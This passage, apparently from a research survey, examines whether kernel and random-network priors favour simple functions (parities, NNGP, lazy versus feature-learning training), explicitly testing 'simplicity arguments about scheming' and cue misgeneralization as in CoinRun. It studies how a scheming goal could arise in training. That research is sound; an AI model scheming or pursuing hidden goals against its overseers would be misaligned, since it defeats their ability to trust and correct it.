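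Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, proved that the parities are the eigenfunctions for fully connected networks of any depth when all inputs are equally likely. The proof is short. All the inputs have the same length, so the kernel depends only on the angle between them and has the form $K(x,y)=\Phi\bigl(\tfrac1d\sum_i x_iy_i\bigr)$. Now average $\chi_S(y)$ against the kernel and substitute $z_i=x_iy_i$, which means that $y_i=x_iz_i$:

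$$\mathbb E_y\bigl[K(x,y)\,\chi_S(y)\bigr]=\chi_S(x)\;\mathbb E_z\Bigl[\Phi\bigl(\tfrac1d\textstyle\sum_i z_i\bigr)\,\chi_S(z)\Bigr].$$

The average over $z$ does not involve $x$, so it is the eigenvalue. Shuffling the entries of $z$ leaves their sum unchanged, so the eigenvalue depends only on how many positions $S$ contains.

Degree is the counterpart of frequency on the circle, since a parity of high degree changes sign when almost any entry changes. With seven entries, Bietti and Mairal's ReLU kernel has an eigenvalue of 0.393 for the constant function, 0.143 for a single entry, 0.024 for a product of two, 0.0027 for a product of four and 0.0018 for a product of six. The eigenvalues for products of three, five and seven entries are zero, like those of the odd frequencies above 1 on the circle. Yang and Salman showed that when $d$ is large, each additional degree shrinks the eigenvalue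 by a factor of order $d$, as on the sphere.

### Short but hard, long but easy

The parity of all the bits has the highest possible degree, yet a very short program can compute it. Its values for every input, listed in counting order, form a string that can be built by starting with a 0 and repeatedly appending an inverted copy of everything so far.

Yang and Salman proved that the eigenvalues never increase from one even degree to the next, or from one odd degree to the next. With 30 bits, the full parity therefore has the smallest eigenvalue of all $2^{29}$ parities of even degree. Its learnability is at most $n/2^{29}$, an equal share of Simon and colleagues' total of $n$, or about 0.002 with a million examples. To reach a learnability of 0.9, kernel regression would need about 483 million examples, 45% of all possible inputs. This limit applies to a fully connected network of any depth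 with any activation function.

If each weight in a weighted sum of 1,000 bits, $f(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i$, is an arbitrary 16-bit number, the weights take 16,000 bits to write down. For nearly all choices of weights, no program that computes the function is much shorter, since there are far fewer short programs than lists of weights. But the function has degree 1, and for Bietti and Mairal's kernel the formula gives it a learnability of about 0.86 after only 5,000 examples.

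The parity of three particular bits out of the same 1,000 has a far shorter description, but the kernel learns almost nothing of it. Naming the three positions takes 28 bits, plus a fixed number of bits for the instruction to multiply, compared with 16,000 bits for the function the kernel learns easily. Like the cubic harmonics on the sphere, the 166,167,000 parities of this kind share one eigenvalue, so with 5,000 examples none can have a learnability above 0.00003.

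A simplicity argument about scheming that measures a goal by how briefly one can state it therefore gets no direct support from kernel eigenvalues.

### Random networks as a prior

The NNGP, the distribution over functions given by infinitely wide networks with random weights, offers another way to look for a bias toward short descriptions. We can ask how often a random network computes a function, rather than how many examples the function requires. Let $P(f)$ be the probability that randomly chosen parameters produce the function $f$. This is the share of parameter space that produces $f$, weighted by the initialization distribution.

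At infinite width, the outputs on any set of inputs follow a Gaussian distribution whose covariance is the NNGP kernel. A draw from this distribution is a sum over the kernel's eigenfunctions,

$$f=\sum_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\;\omega_i\,\phi_i,$$

where the $\omega_i$ are independent standard normal numbers. Eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues dominate most draws. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers and seven bits of input, Yang and Salman found that the constant function accounts for more than 80% of the variance, so a typical random network of this kind gives nearly the same output everywhere.

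Unlike the NNGP kernel, the NTK describes the training of all the layers. Yang and Salman compared the two across many settings and found that the NTK usually gives more of its weight to high degrees than the NNGP kernel does. When they trained networks on polynomial targets, training the last layer alone did meaningfully better than training every layer only if the target was constant.

$P(f)$ is a prior in the Bayesian sense. If a learner accepts only functions that fit the training set $S$ perfectly, then Bayes' rule gives each of them the probability

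$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(S)$ is the total prior probability of the functions that fit. The data rule out some functions but do not change the relative odds of those that remain. If two policies behave identically in training and differently afterwards, then for this learner the odds between them are the same as before it saw any data.

### What random networks compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated these probabilities for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, possible functions, almost all of which the network could express. They sampled up to $10^{10}$ sets of random parameters and counted how often each function came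 up.

Some functions appeared repeatedly in the sample, which would almost certainly contain no repeats if every function were equally likely. The probability of the function of rank $r$ closely followed Zipf's law, $P(r)=1/(r\ln 2^{128})$, which gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%. Extended to all $2^{128}$ functions, the law implies probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude. The sample could directly confirm only about the first ten of these, and the rest is extrapolation.

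Valle Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity by writing each function as a string of 128 answers and computing the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity. This measure, taken from file compression, counts the distinct patterns an algorithm uses to build the string. It is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. Every high-probability function had low complexity. Changing the distribution of the random parameters had very little effect on the probabilities.

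### An upper bound without a lower bound

Valle Pérez and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect this pattern, an upper bound on the probability of any output of a simple mapping:

$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

Here $\tilde K(f)$ is the approximate complexity of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network but not on $f$.

One can see why such a bound holds by imagining someone who knows the architecture and the distribution of initial parameters. In principle they could work out $P(f)$ for every function and assign each one a codeword, with shorter codewords for more probable functions. A standard result in coding theory says that $f$ then needs a codeword of only about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits. The description of the network together with the codeword is a program that outputs $f$, so

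$$K(f)\le\log_2\frac{1}{P(f)}+c,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad P(f)\le2^{-K(f)+c},$$

where $K(f)$ is the true Kolmogorov complexity and $c$ covers the description of the network. A probable function must therefore be simple.

The argument uses only one fact about the network, that it has a short description. It would hold equally well for a network that gave every function the same probability, $2^{-128}$, since no string of 128 bits has a complexity much above 128. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) showed in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* that infinitely wide networks with the tanh activation function, a smooth S-shaped curve, approach this uniform distribution as their depth and the scale of their weights go to infinity. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not prove that a mapping is biased.

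"Every probable function is simple" does not imply "every simple function is probable". The second claim needs a lower bound, such as $P(f)\ge2^{-\beta K(f)}$ for some constant $\beta$. For random computer programs, Levin proved bounds in both directions in 1974:

$$2^{-K(x)}\le P(x)\le2^{-K(x)+O(1)}.$$

The lower bound holds because the shortest program for $x$ has $K(x)$ bits, and a sequence of coin flips produces that program with probability $2^{-K(x)}$. This reasoning does not apply to random weights, because a network's weights are not a program in a general-purpose language, and a function with a short program may occupy only a tiny part of parameter space.

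Valle Pérez and colleagues mention statistical lower bounds, which imply that sampled outputs typically lie close to the upper bound. Because these bounds concern the outputs that sampling tends to produce, they give no useful lower bound for a simple function that sampling almost never produces.

Mingard and colleagues found a candidate for such a function on five bits. Its string of 32 answers is "1001" repeated eight times, and it did not appear in $10^8$ random networks. The answer is 1 exactly when the last two bits agree, so the function is a parity of degree 2. Their example of an ordinary simple function, "0011" repeated eight times, copies the fourth bit and so has degree 1. The two strings are about equally easy to describe, but the kernel's measure distinguishes them. There are $2^{32}$ functions on five bits, so $10^8$ samples would probably miss a function of average probability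 too. The missing function is therefore not necessarily rarer than average, but its probability is evidently much lower than its short description would suggest.

Mingard and colleagues cite an argument that functions like this, with low complexity and low probability, come from unusually simple parameter settings. Such settings are rare, so the total probability of all these functions is small. A random sample of functions will therefore rarely include one, but someone interested in a particular function still has to find out whether it is one of them.

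### Why a universal prior needs both bounds

The lower bound would allow a learner to pick up every simple function from few examples. Suppose a learner starts with the prior $P$ and always predicts the label to which it assigns more probability. Each time it makes a mistake, it discards functions that held at least half of the remaining probability. It never discards the true function $f$, whose initial probability was $P(f)$, so it can make at most $\log_2(1/P(f))$ mistakes. If $P(f)\ge2^{-\beta K(f)}$, that is at most $\beta K(f)$ mistakes, whatever kind of regularity $f$ has.

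With such a prior and $\beta=1$, a learner would make at most $28 + c$ mistakes on the parity of three bits out of 1,000, where $c$ is the fixed number of bits needed for the instruction. Kernel regression needs a number of examples comparable to the number of possible triples, and that number grows exponentially with the length of the description. So the kernels of fully connected networks do not behave like a universal simplicity prior, which makes all simple functions probable and all complex ones improbable.

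The upper bound implies that if a random network computes a function with substantial probability, that function has a short description. A simplicity argument about scheming instead infers that a function is probable because it is simple. That inference needs at least the lower bound, which nobody has proved for neural networks and which the parity examples count against. Even the lower bound would not be enough, because many other simple functions would get the same guarantee.

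Mingard and colleagues report that networks can also do worse than chance on a simple function, parity. Changing any one bit of an input reverses its parity, so all the nearest neighbors of a held-out input have the opposite label, and a method that predicts from similar inputs tends to give the wrong answer. They relate this to the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that no learning method beats chance on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible target functions. A network that does better than chance on most simple targets must therefore do worse than chance on some others, and parity is one of these.

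### The strength of the bias depends on the network

Yang and Salman repeated the seven-bit experiment with 10,000 random networks for each of several designs. With ReLU units, one function came up more than 10% of the time. When they switched to erf, an S-shaped activation function, and raised the variance parameter of the weights to 4, no function came up twice. The difference comes from the eigenvalues. In a 32-layer erf network with that variance and no bias terms, all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, so in the limit of infinite width the network is equally likely to compute any function whose output flips when all its input bits flip.

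Their theorem that eigenvalues cannot increase with degree among the even degrees or among the odd degrees still holds in this case. For fully connected networks on bits, changing the activation function or the weights can therefore remove the preference for low degree, but cannot turn it into a preference for high degree among parities whose degrees are all even or all odd. As networks get deeper, the share of their total weight on a given high degree rises and then falls. Yang and Salman saw the same pattern in trained ReLU networks, where the best depth increased with the degree of the target.

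In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the published version of the 2023 preprint, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of how much bias a network needs. They varied the standard deviation of the initial weights, $\sigma_w$, from 1 to 8 in tanh networks with 10 layers of 40 units, and estimated the prior at each setting from $10^8$ random networks.

The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so complex functions can be more probable in total even when each simple function is much more probable than each complex one. At $\sigma_w=1$, the probability of a function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, which canceled this growth and gave each level of complexity about the same total probability. At $\sigma_w=8$, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were still $10^{25}$ times more probable than the average function.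 But the average probability is only $3\times10^{-39}$, so each of the simplest functions had a probability of about $3\times10^{-14}$, and random networks nearly always computed complex functions.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors on them, using 1,000 random starts for each target, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with $\sigma_w=8$ generalized significantly worse than the others. On very complex targets, both kinds did badly. A learner that chose at random among the $2^{64}$ functions fitting the training data did no better than chance. The experiment changed the strength of the bias but kept the architecture and training method the same, so it is better evidence than a correlation would be that the bias causes good generalization. However, settings as extreme as $\sigma_w=8$ are uncommon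 in practice, and the bias of ReLU networks barely changed with $\sigma_w$.

### Which kind of simplicity the experiments measure

These experiments do not separate brevity from smoothness very well. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's Lempel-Ziv complexity correlated with the size of its smallest logical expression and with two measures of how sensitive its output is to changes in the input, which is a form of roughness. If sensitive functions also tend to have long descriptions, a sample of random networks will show a bias toward simplicity under either definition. Parity separates the two because it has a short description but maximal sensitivity, and the networks' behavior on it fits a bias toward smoothness rather than brevity.

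The experiments on images did not use description length. Mingard and colleagues trained networks of width 200 on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Increasing $\sigma_w$ or the number of layers made generalization worse. They measured complexity on the digits by the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the boundaries between classes are packed around the data. By this measure a function is simple if small changes to an image seldom change its label, which is again a kind of smoothness. As expected, random networks with larger weights computed functions with denser boundaries. In the 2023 preprint, they wrote that they knew of no earlier comparison of different complexity measures on such image collections.

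### Does gradient descent follow the prior?

All of this concerns random networks, but developers train their networks by gradient descent. To extend it to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD samples the parameter settings with zero training error close to uniformly, an assumption they called informal. If SGD does this, the probability that training ends at a function $f$ would be close to the Bayesian posterior $P(f\mid S)$.

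*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and others, 2021) later compared the two probabilities directly. In their summary, Mingard and colleagues report that the probabilities approximately agreed for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on two image datasets and one dataset of film reviews, under typical training settings. This suggests that SGD selects a given function about as often as a procedure that draws random parameters and keeps only those that fit the data.

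Mingard and colleagues tested the idea again on seven bits. They predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions by multiplying the prior probability of each complexity level by the chance that the best functions at that level fit the training set. The predictions captured the main trends in 1,000 training runs for several targets and training-set sizes, with $\sigma_w=1$ and $\sigma_w=8$. They also approximated the infinite-width posterior by training only the last layer of a network with 16,384 units per layer. This approximation closely matched the results for networks of width 40.

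Lee and colleagues' result on wide networks implies that the agreement cannot be exact in general, because training all the layers does not usually produce samples from any Bayesian posterior. Mingard and colleagues recorded each function when the network first reached zero training error, so their comparison does not cover further training. The seven-bit test grouped functions by complexity and shows that SGD finds functions of about the right complexity. It does not show which functions SGD prefers at that level, and these can behave very differently on new inputs.

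Mingard and colleagues separate the question of why large networks generalize at all from the question of why some generalize better than others. They think the prior largely explains the first, but they expect the optimizer to matter for the second, and they cite a study in which training with small batches improved generalization by up to 5%. They also suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases the optimizer introduces. They think SGD probably makes feature learning possible, and that feature learning probably helps explain why neural networks outperform other methods on large data sets.

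## Where do kernel predictions fail once networks learn features?

Kernel theory is poor at predicting how many examples a network needs to learn a function of a few inputs, and which of several agreeing cues the network will rely on. Both depend on feature learning, the change in a network's internal representations during training, which the kernel limit excludes. The theory does better early in training, on small data sets, and at predicting which of two tasks is harder.

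### Scaling determines whether hidden units move

Great width alone does not stop a network from learning features. Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units,

$$f(x)=s\sum_{j=1}^{m}v_j\,\sigma(u_j\cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function, the weights $u_j$ and $v_j$ start at order 1, and $s$ is a fixed factor. The gradient with respect to $u_j$ is of order $s$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ moves each unit by order $\eta s$. The $m$ small movements all push the output the same way and change it by order $m\cdot s\cdot\eta s$. Fitting the labels requires a change of order 1, hence a learning rate of about $1/(ms^2)$, and each unit then moves by order

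$$\eta s=\frac{1}{ms}.$$

The kernel limit uses $s=1/\sqrt m$, so each unit moves by order $1/\sqrt m$, or about 1% at a width of 10,000. The mean-field scaling uses $s=1/m$ and a learning rate proportional to $m$, so each unit moves by order 1 at any width.

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) used the term "lazy training" for when a model behaves like its first-order expansion throughout training. They showed that almost any model trains lazily if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant, because tiny changes in the parameters are then enough to fit the labels. In one experiment, they trained networks to fit a function of 100 inputs generated by a network with three hidden units. Test error rose with width under the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling but stayed close to zero under the $1/m$ scaling. *Six Lectures on Linearized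 Neural Networks* (2023) likewise describes the linear regime as a byproduct of particular parametrizations.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to deep networks. They considered scalings in which each layer's weights, each layer's initial variance and the learning rate may depend on the width. If such a scaling lets the output change during training without diverging, its infinite-width limit either follows a fixed kernel or learns features, but not both. Their proof covers tanh and a smoothed ReLU, for a number of training steps that does not grow with the width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) develops a similar classification for adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

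The default scaling in common software has a kernel limit because the learning rate must shrink in proportion to $1/m$ to keep the output stable. Yang and Hu proposed the maximal update parametrization, in which every layer changes as much as stability allows. On a word-embedding task and an image task with few examples per class, its feature-learning limit outperformed both the kernel limit and finite-width networks, and the finite networks came closer to the feature-learning limit as they grew wider. An ordinary network with the default scaling can still learn features because its width is finite.

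Two more of Yang and Hu's results affect arguments that start from random networks. In every feature-learning limit of this family, the network outputs zero for all inputs before training. The NNGP prior describes a spread of random functions at initialization, so it has no counterpart in these limits, and Yang and Hu call them incompatible with any Bayesian perspective.

Second, the function a network computes no longer determines what it will learn next. A newly initialized network in the feature-learning limit outputs zero everywhere, and so does a ReLU network whose units have all become inactive through training at a very large learning rate. Another training step changes the first network but not the second. In the kernel limit, the current function and the kernel completely determine the next step.

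### Two cues that always agree

A model small enough to solve by hand shows how the scaling affects what a network learns. Suppose every training input is either $(2,1)$ with label $+1$ or $(-2,-1)$ with label $-1$. The two coordinates are cues that always agree in training, and any weights $\beta$ with $2\beta_1+\beta_2=1$ fit the labels exactly. The cues disagree on the new input $(2,-1)$.

Kernel regression with the ordinary dot product as its kernel gives the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, $\beta=(0.4,\,0.2)$. Its output on the conflicting input is $0.8-0.2=0.6$, so both cues affect it.

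Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a network that computes the same linear functions but has squared parameters:

$$f(x)=\sum_i\bigl(p_i^2-q_i^2\bigr)x_i,\qquad \beta_i=p_i^2-q_i^2 .$$

The model is equivalent to a diagonal linear network, in which each hidden unit connects to only one input. All the $p_i$ and $q_i$ start at the same value $\alpha$, so the output starts at zero. Because the parameters are squared, the gradient with respect to $p_i$ is proportional to $p_i$ itself, and the parameters grow exponentially. The first cue is twice as large as the second, so its parameter grows at twice the rate. If $\alpha$ is tiny, both parameters need to grow by a large factor, and the first fits the labels before the second becomes noticeable. If $\alpha$ is large, a slight change in each parameter is enough to fit the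 labels, so the exponential growth is practically linear and the network behaves like kernel regression.

Woodworth and colleagues solved the model for every $\alpha$. For these inputs, their theorem gives $\beta_i=2\alpha^2\sinh(\nu x_i)$, where $x=(2,1)$ and $\nu$ is the number that makes the model fit the labels.

| Starting value $\alpha$ | Weight on first cue | Weight on second cue | Output on $(2,-1)$ |
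|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.199 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.467 | 0.067 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 0.496 | 0.007 | 0.99 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the limit of small $\alpha$, training minimizes the L1 norm of the weights (the sum of their absolute values), which is smallest when all the weight goes to the larger cue. Woodworth and colleagues point out that no kernel has the L1 norm as its norm, so no fixed kernel can reproduce this bias.

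With two cues, the kernel and the feature-learning network agree on the sign of the answer, but with more cues they can disagree. Suppose one cue of size 2 always agrees in training with ten cues of size 1, and a new input sets the large cue against all the small ones. Kernel regression gives each cue a weight proportional to its size and outputs $(4-10)/14=-0.43$. The diagonal network with tiny starting weights relies on the large cue alone and outputs $+1$. A designer who used kernel theory to predict which cue controls this network's behavior when the cues conflict would therefore get the wrong answer.

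The designer's intent does not affect which cue the network relies on. Measuring the first of the two original cues in larger units, so that its value fell from 2 to 0.5, would make the network rely on the second cue instead. In CoinRun, the coin and the end of the level were also cues that always agreed in training, but this model is much too different from an agent that learns from pixels and rewards to predict which cue the agent would follow.

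The balance of the starting weights matters as well as their scale. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) found that a diagonal network can stay in the kernel regime even from very small starting weights if those weights are split very unevenly between a unit's input and output sides. Woodworth and colleagues' guarantee of getting close to the L1 solution requires exponentially small starting weights, whereas moderately large ones guarantee the kernel solution. Deeper versions of their model reach the L1 regime sooner as the starting weights shrink. A real network may well lie between the two regimes, as in the middle rows of the table.

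### Functions of a few inputs

Relying on few inputs reduces the number of examples needed when the target depends on few inputs. Woodworth and colleagues consider a linear target with $r$ nonzero weights among $d$. The L1 solution generalizes well from a number of examples proportional to $r\log d$, while the kernel solution needs a number proportional to $d$.

For products of inputs the difference can be larger. Let each input be $d$ random bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, and let the target be

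$$f^*(x)=x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3,$$

where the learner does not know which three positions matter. The kernel of a fully connected network treats all positions alike, so the last term is as hard for it as any other parity of three bits, and learning the whole target takes a number of examples on the order of $d^3$. The two shorter terms do not help the kernel with the long one, because kernel regression is linear in the labels and fits each term as if the others were absent.

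In a network whose hidden units move, the shorter terms do help. Consider one hidden unit with weights $w$ and follow the gradient on each weight, averaged over the inputs:

1. The gradient on $w_1$ is proportional to the correlation between the label and $x_1$, which is 1. For any position outside the three, this correlation is zero apart from sampling noise.
2. The gradient on $w_2$ comes mainly from the term $x_1x_2$ and is proportional to $w_1$. It is small at first and becomes large once $w_1$ has grown.
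3. The gradient on $w_3$ comes from $x_1x_2x_3$ and is proportional to $w_1w_2$, so it becomes large once both of those weights have grown.

The first step needs roughly a constant multiple of $d$ examples for the signal to stand out from the sampling noise. With $n$ examples, the noise in each of the $d$ correlations is typically about $\sqrt{3/n}$, which gives a total length of about $\sqrt{3d/n}$ over all positions. For $d=100$ and 3,000 examples, that is about 0.3, against a signal of 1. The later steps have signals of similar strength by the time they begin. This estimate is rough, but it explains why a two-layer network that learns features can manage with about $d$ examples while a fixed kernel needs about $d^3$.

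Targets of this kind are called staircase functions because each term adds one new variable to those in an earlier term. *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon, 2026) traces them to work by Abbe and several coauthors. In 2022, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz showed that a generalized form of the staircase property is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for SGD to learn functions of a few inputs this efficiently with two-layer networks. In 2023, they introduced leap complexity to describe targets that lack this property. A function's leap is the largest number of new variables that any term adds at once, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The staircase above has a leap of 1, $x_1+x_1x_2x_3$ has a leap of 2, and $x_1x_2x_3$ alone has a leap of 3.

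The bare product is harder because it has no lower-degree term for the network to learn first. The gradient on $w_1$ is proportional to $w_2w_3$, and both weights start at about $1/\sqrt d$, so the signal is of order $1/d$ instead of 1. Detecting it above the noise in a single training step would take on the order of $d^3$ examples, as many as the kernel needs. Many small steps can succeed with fewer, because the signal for each of the three weights gets stronger as they grow.

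The full staircase includes the bare product as one of its terms and takes longer to describe, yet a feature-learning network learns the staircase far more easily than the product alone. Feature learning therefore weakens the link between high degree and difficulty that holds for kernels, but it doesn't make targets easier to learn just because they have short descriptions. Difficulty depends on whether the simpler parts of the target help the network find the more complicated ones.

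### Measured gaps on images

Uniformly random bits are the worst case for a kernel, since nothing in the inputs indicates which positions matter. Photographs have much more structure, and experiments on them show mixed results on how much a network gains from learning features.

Chizat and colleagues trained widened versions of two standard image networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They trained each network once normally and once with its output multiplied by $10^7$, which forces it into the lazy regime. Test accuracy fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for VGG-11 and from 91.0% to 56.7% for ResNet-18.

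Fixed features cannot explain all of this gap. The lazy networks reached only 61.0% and 55.0% on their training images, which a kernel method run to completion would fit. Chizat and colleagues attribute this failure to poor conditioning, meaning that some eigenvalues are so small that training hardly fits their eigenfunctions. They also list other linear methods that learn no representation, two of which scored 82.3% and 84.2% without extra shifted or flipped training images. The normally trained ResNet beats the better of these by about 7 points, compared with 34 for the lazy ResNet. The comparison is loose because the methods differ in many ways, but one linearized network's poor score does not show how well fixed features can do.

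*On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) compared networks with their own kernels at initialization. According to one reader's summary of what appears to be this study, the kernels were less accurate than the networks by about 0.5 percentage points on handwritten digits, 13 on CIFAR and 18 on a subset of ImageNet. Widening the networks closed part of the gap. The figures suggest that a fixed kernel is nearly sufficient for easy tasks and falls behind on hard ones. A comparison in the study complicates this reading. Other researchers' widened VGG-11 and ResNet-18 networks had larger gaps on CIFAR-10 than the study's own networks had on the ImageNet subset, although the ImageNet images should require more feature learning. The study warns that differences in method make such comparisons unreliable.

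The number of training examples also affects the gap. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard trained networks and their linearized versions to distinguish two groups of five CIFAR-10 classes. The two did about equally well with about a thousand images, and some of the networks did much better than their linearized versions only when trained on more data. They explain that a network can fit a small data set without moving far from its initial parameters, so the linear approximation remains accurate.

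Kernel theory also remains accurate early in training. In *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues proved that a two-layer network at first makes nearly the same predictions as a simple linear model, provided that the inputs have many roughly independent coordinates. If the data vary about equally in every direction, the agreement lasts until the linear model is close to its best. The width need only be slightly larger than the number of input coordinates, far less than the kernel limit requires, and the network can leave the kernel regime afterwards. Since the theory is not limited to enormous widths, it is less surprising that ordinary networks learn low frequencies first.

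### What the initial kernel still predicts

The kernel may correctly rank tasks by difficulty even where it mispredicts the network's accuracy. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested this by computing a network's initial kernel on CIFAR-10 images and replacing each image's real label with the sign of one of the kernel's eigenfunctions. They repeated this for eigenfunctions among the first thousand, using a fully connected network, a small convolutional network (LeNet) and a ResNet-18. In all three, accuracy fell as the eigenvalue got smaller. For the ResNet, they also showed that training took longer and moved the parameters farther as the eigenvalue fell.

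A second set of tasks gave the same ordering. The labels depended on which side of a flat boundary an image-sized input fell, and the initial kernel predicted which orientations of the boundary would be hard for a convolutional network to learn. This supports a limited version of the second step of the inference from kernels to goals, which goes from the kernel's bias to that of real networks. At least for these artificial tasks, the order of difficulty can be the same for networks that learn features as for the initial kernel.

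Networks did much better than their kernels on the flat boundaries but much worse on the eigenfunctions. For the 400th eigenfunction, a linearized ResNet-18 reached a test accuracy of 92.8%, while the ordinary network reached 64.7%. Feature learning lowered accuracy by 28 points on a target that suited the initial kernel well.

### The kernel turns toward the labels

A network's tangent kernel is still well defined when it changes: at any moment it is the inner product of the current gradients. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured how well a kernel $K$ fits a target $f$ by the alignment

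$$A(f)=\mathbb E_{x,x'}\bigl[f(x)\,K(x,x')\,f(x')\bigr],$$

which is large when inputs with the same label have similar gradients. For an eigenfunction, the alignment is its eigenvalue.

Training tends to raise the kernel's alignment with the target because each hidden unit moves in a direction that makes its response correlate with the labels. The kernel contains products of these responses at pairs of inputs, so it gains a component close to the product of the two labels, which is positive for inputs of the same class and negative otherwise. In a LeNet trained on the two groups of CIFAR-10 classes, the share of the labels that lay along the kernel's top 50 eigenvectors grew substantially during training. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a LeNet on the 500th eigenfunction of its initial kernel, alignment with that function rose far more than with any of the other 999 they tracked,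 and the relative order of the others hardly changed.

This explains why networks fit their training labels much faster than fixed kernels do, since the error now lies along a direction with a large eigenvalue. But many functions fit the training labels, and the kernel can align with one that is wrong on other inputs. For the 400th eigenfunction, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a new linear model with the kernel of the trained ResNet-18. The model fitted the training labels quickly but scored 57.8% on the test images, compared with 92.8% for the initial kernel. On the real classes of CIFAR-10, the same kind of change in the kernel improved the test accuracy of some networks.

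### Smoothness according to an adapted kernel

The diagonal network with two cues shows what a changed kernel does to the ranking of functions. Its tangent kernel at any moment is

$$K(x,x')=4\sum_i\bigl(p_i^2+q_i^2\bigr)\,x_ix_i'.$$

At the start, with all parameters equal to $\alpha$, the kernel is the ordinary dot product multiplied by $8\alpha^2$. After training from tiny weights, $p_1^2$ is 0.5 and the other squares are close to zero, so the kernel is $2x_1x_1'$. Kernel regression with this final kernel gives exactly the weights the network learned, $(0.5,\,0)$. The L1 solution is here the smallest-norm solution for a kernel that depends on the data, although no fixed kernel's norm would select the L1 solution for every data set.

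Something similar holds for a large class of networks under weight decay, a standard penalty of $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ that shrinks the parameters. Suppose that multiplying all the parameters by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^D$, as in a ReLU network with $D$ layers of weights and no bias terms. Training with a squared loss comes to rest where the total gradient is zero:

$$\gamma\,\theta=\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr)\nabla f(x_i).$$

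Now take the dot product of both sides with $\nabla f(x)$. On the left, the scaling property gives $\nabla f(x)\cdot\theta=D f(x)$, and on the right the products of gradients are values of the final kernel $K_T$. Solving for the outputs yields

$$f(x)=k_T(x,X)\,\bigl(\mathbf K_T+\gamma D\,I\bigr)^{-1}y,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is kernel regression with a ridge penalty of $\gamma D$, and the formula requires neither great width nor small movements of the parameters. The trained network has the same relation to its final kernel as a lazy network has to its initial one. In particular, it fits patterns along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues closely and shrinks those with small eigenvalues, so it has a spectral bias relative to the final kernel.

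The formula can't predict anything until the final kernel is known, and that kernel depends on training. Turnbull and colleagues credit Bordelon and Pehlevan with a theory that describes how such kernels evolve throughout training in wide networks, and Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) developed ways to compute the adapted kernel at infinite width. With these theories, one can in principle work out from the data and labels which functions a feature-learning network favors, but the calculation is much harder than for a fixed kernel.

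Turnbull and colleagues' own model is simpler. They multiply the input by a matrix $A$ that training can adjust, and then apply a kernel made of powers of the dot product:

$$K_A(x,x')=\sum_{\ell}\frac{c_\ell}{\ell!}\,(Ax\cdot Ax')^{\ell},$$

with fixed constants $c_\ell$. Training stretches the coordinates on which the target depends and leaves the others alone. If it stretches three coordinates tenfold, the kernel's weight on their product rises by a factor of $(10\cdot10\cdot10)^2$, or a million, and products of other coordinates gain nothing. The limit of about $d^3$ examples applied only to kernels that treat all coordinates alike, so it no longer holds. The model predicted fairly well how the error of two-layer networks fell over time on staircase functions and other polynomials of low degree. Turnbull and colleagues call the agreement a surprise, since they did not derive the model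 from the network by controlled approximations. Its predictions get worse on targets for which individual units take on specialized roles, because the model has no individual units.

Under an adapted kernel, a bias toward smooth functions still allows abrupt changes along the directions that training has stretched, because a function that varies mainly along those directions has a low norm. For example, if training has made a network very sensitive to one small cue, a large change of output in response to that cue adds little to the norm.

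When a network learns features, the labels affect the ranking too, which they cannot do when the kernel is fixed. Labels that favor the coin and labels that favor the wall can produce different kernels from the same game screens, and therefore different rankings of the ways to behave on new screens. Nobody can compute those rankings from the architecture and the screens alone.

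## What simplicity bias do feature-learning networks show?

Networks that learn features tend to fit the strongest and most widely shared patterns in their data first. If those patterns are enough to predict the labels, the networks may never use the others. Researchers call this a simplicity bias, but they have measured simplicity in different ways, including by rank, by the number of hidden units, and by the statistics a classifier relies on. A function can be simpler than another by one of these measures and more complex by a different one.

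### One component at a time

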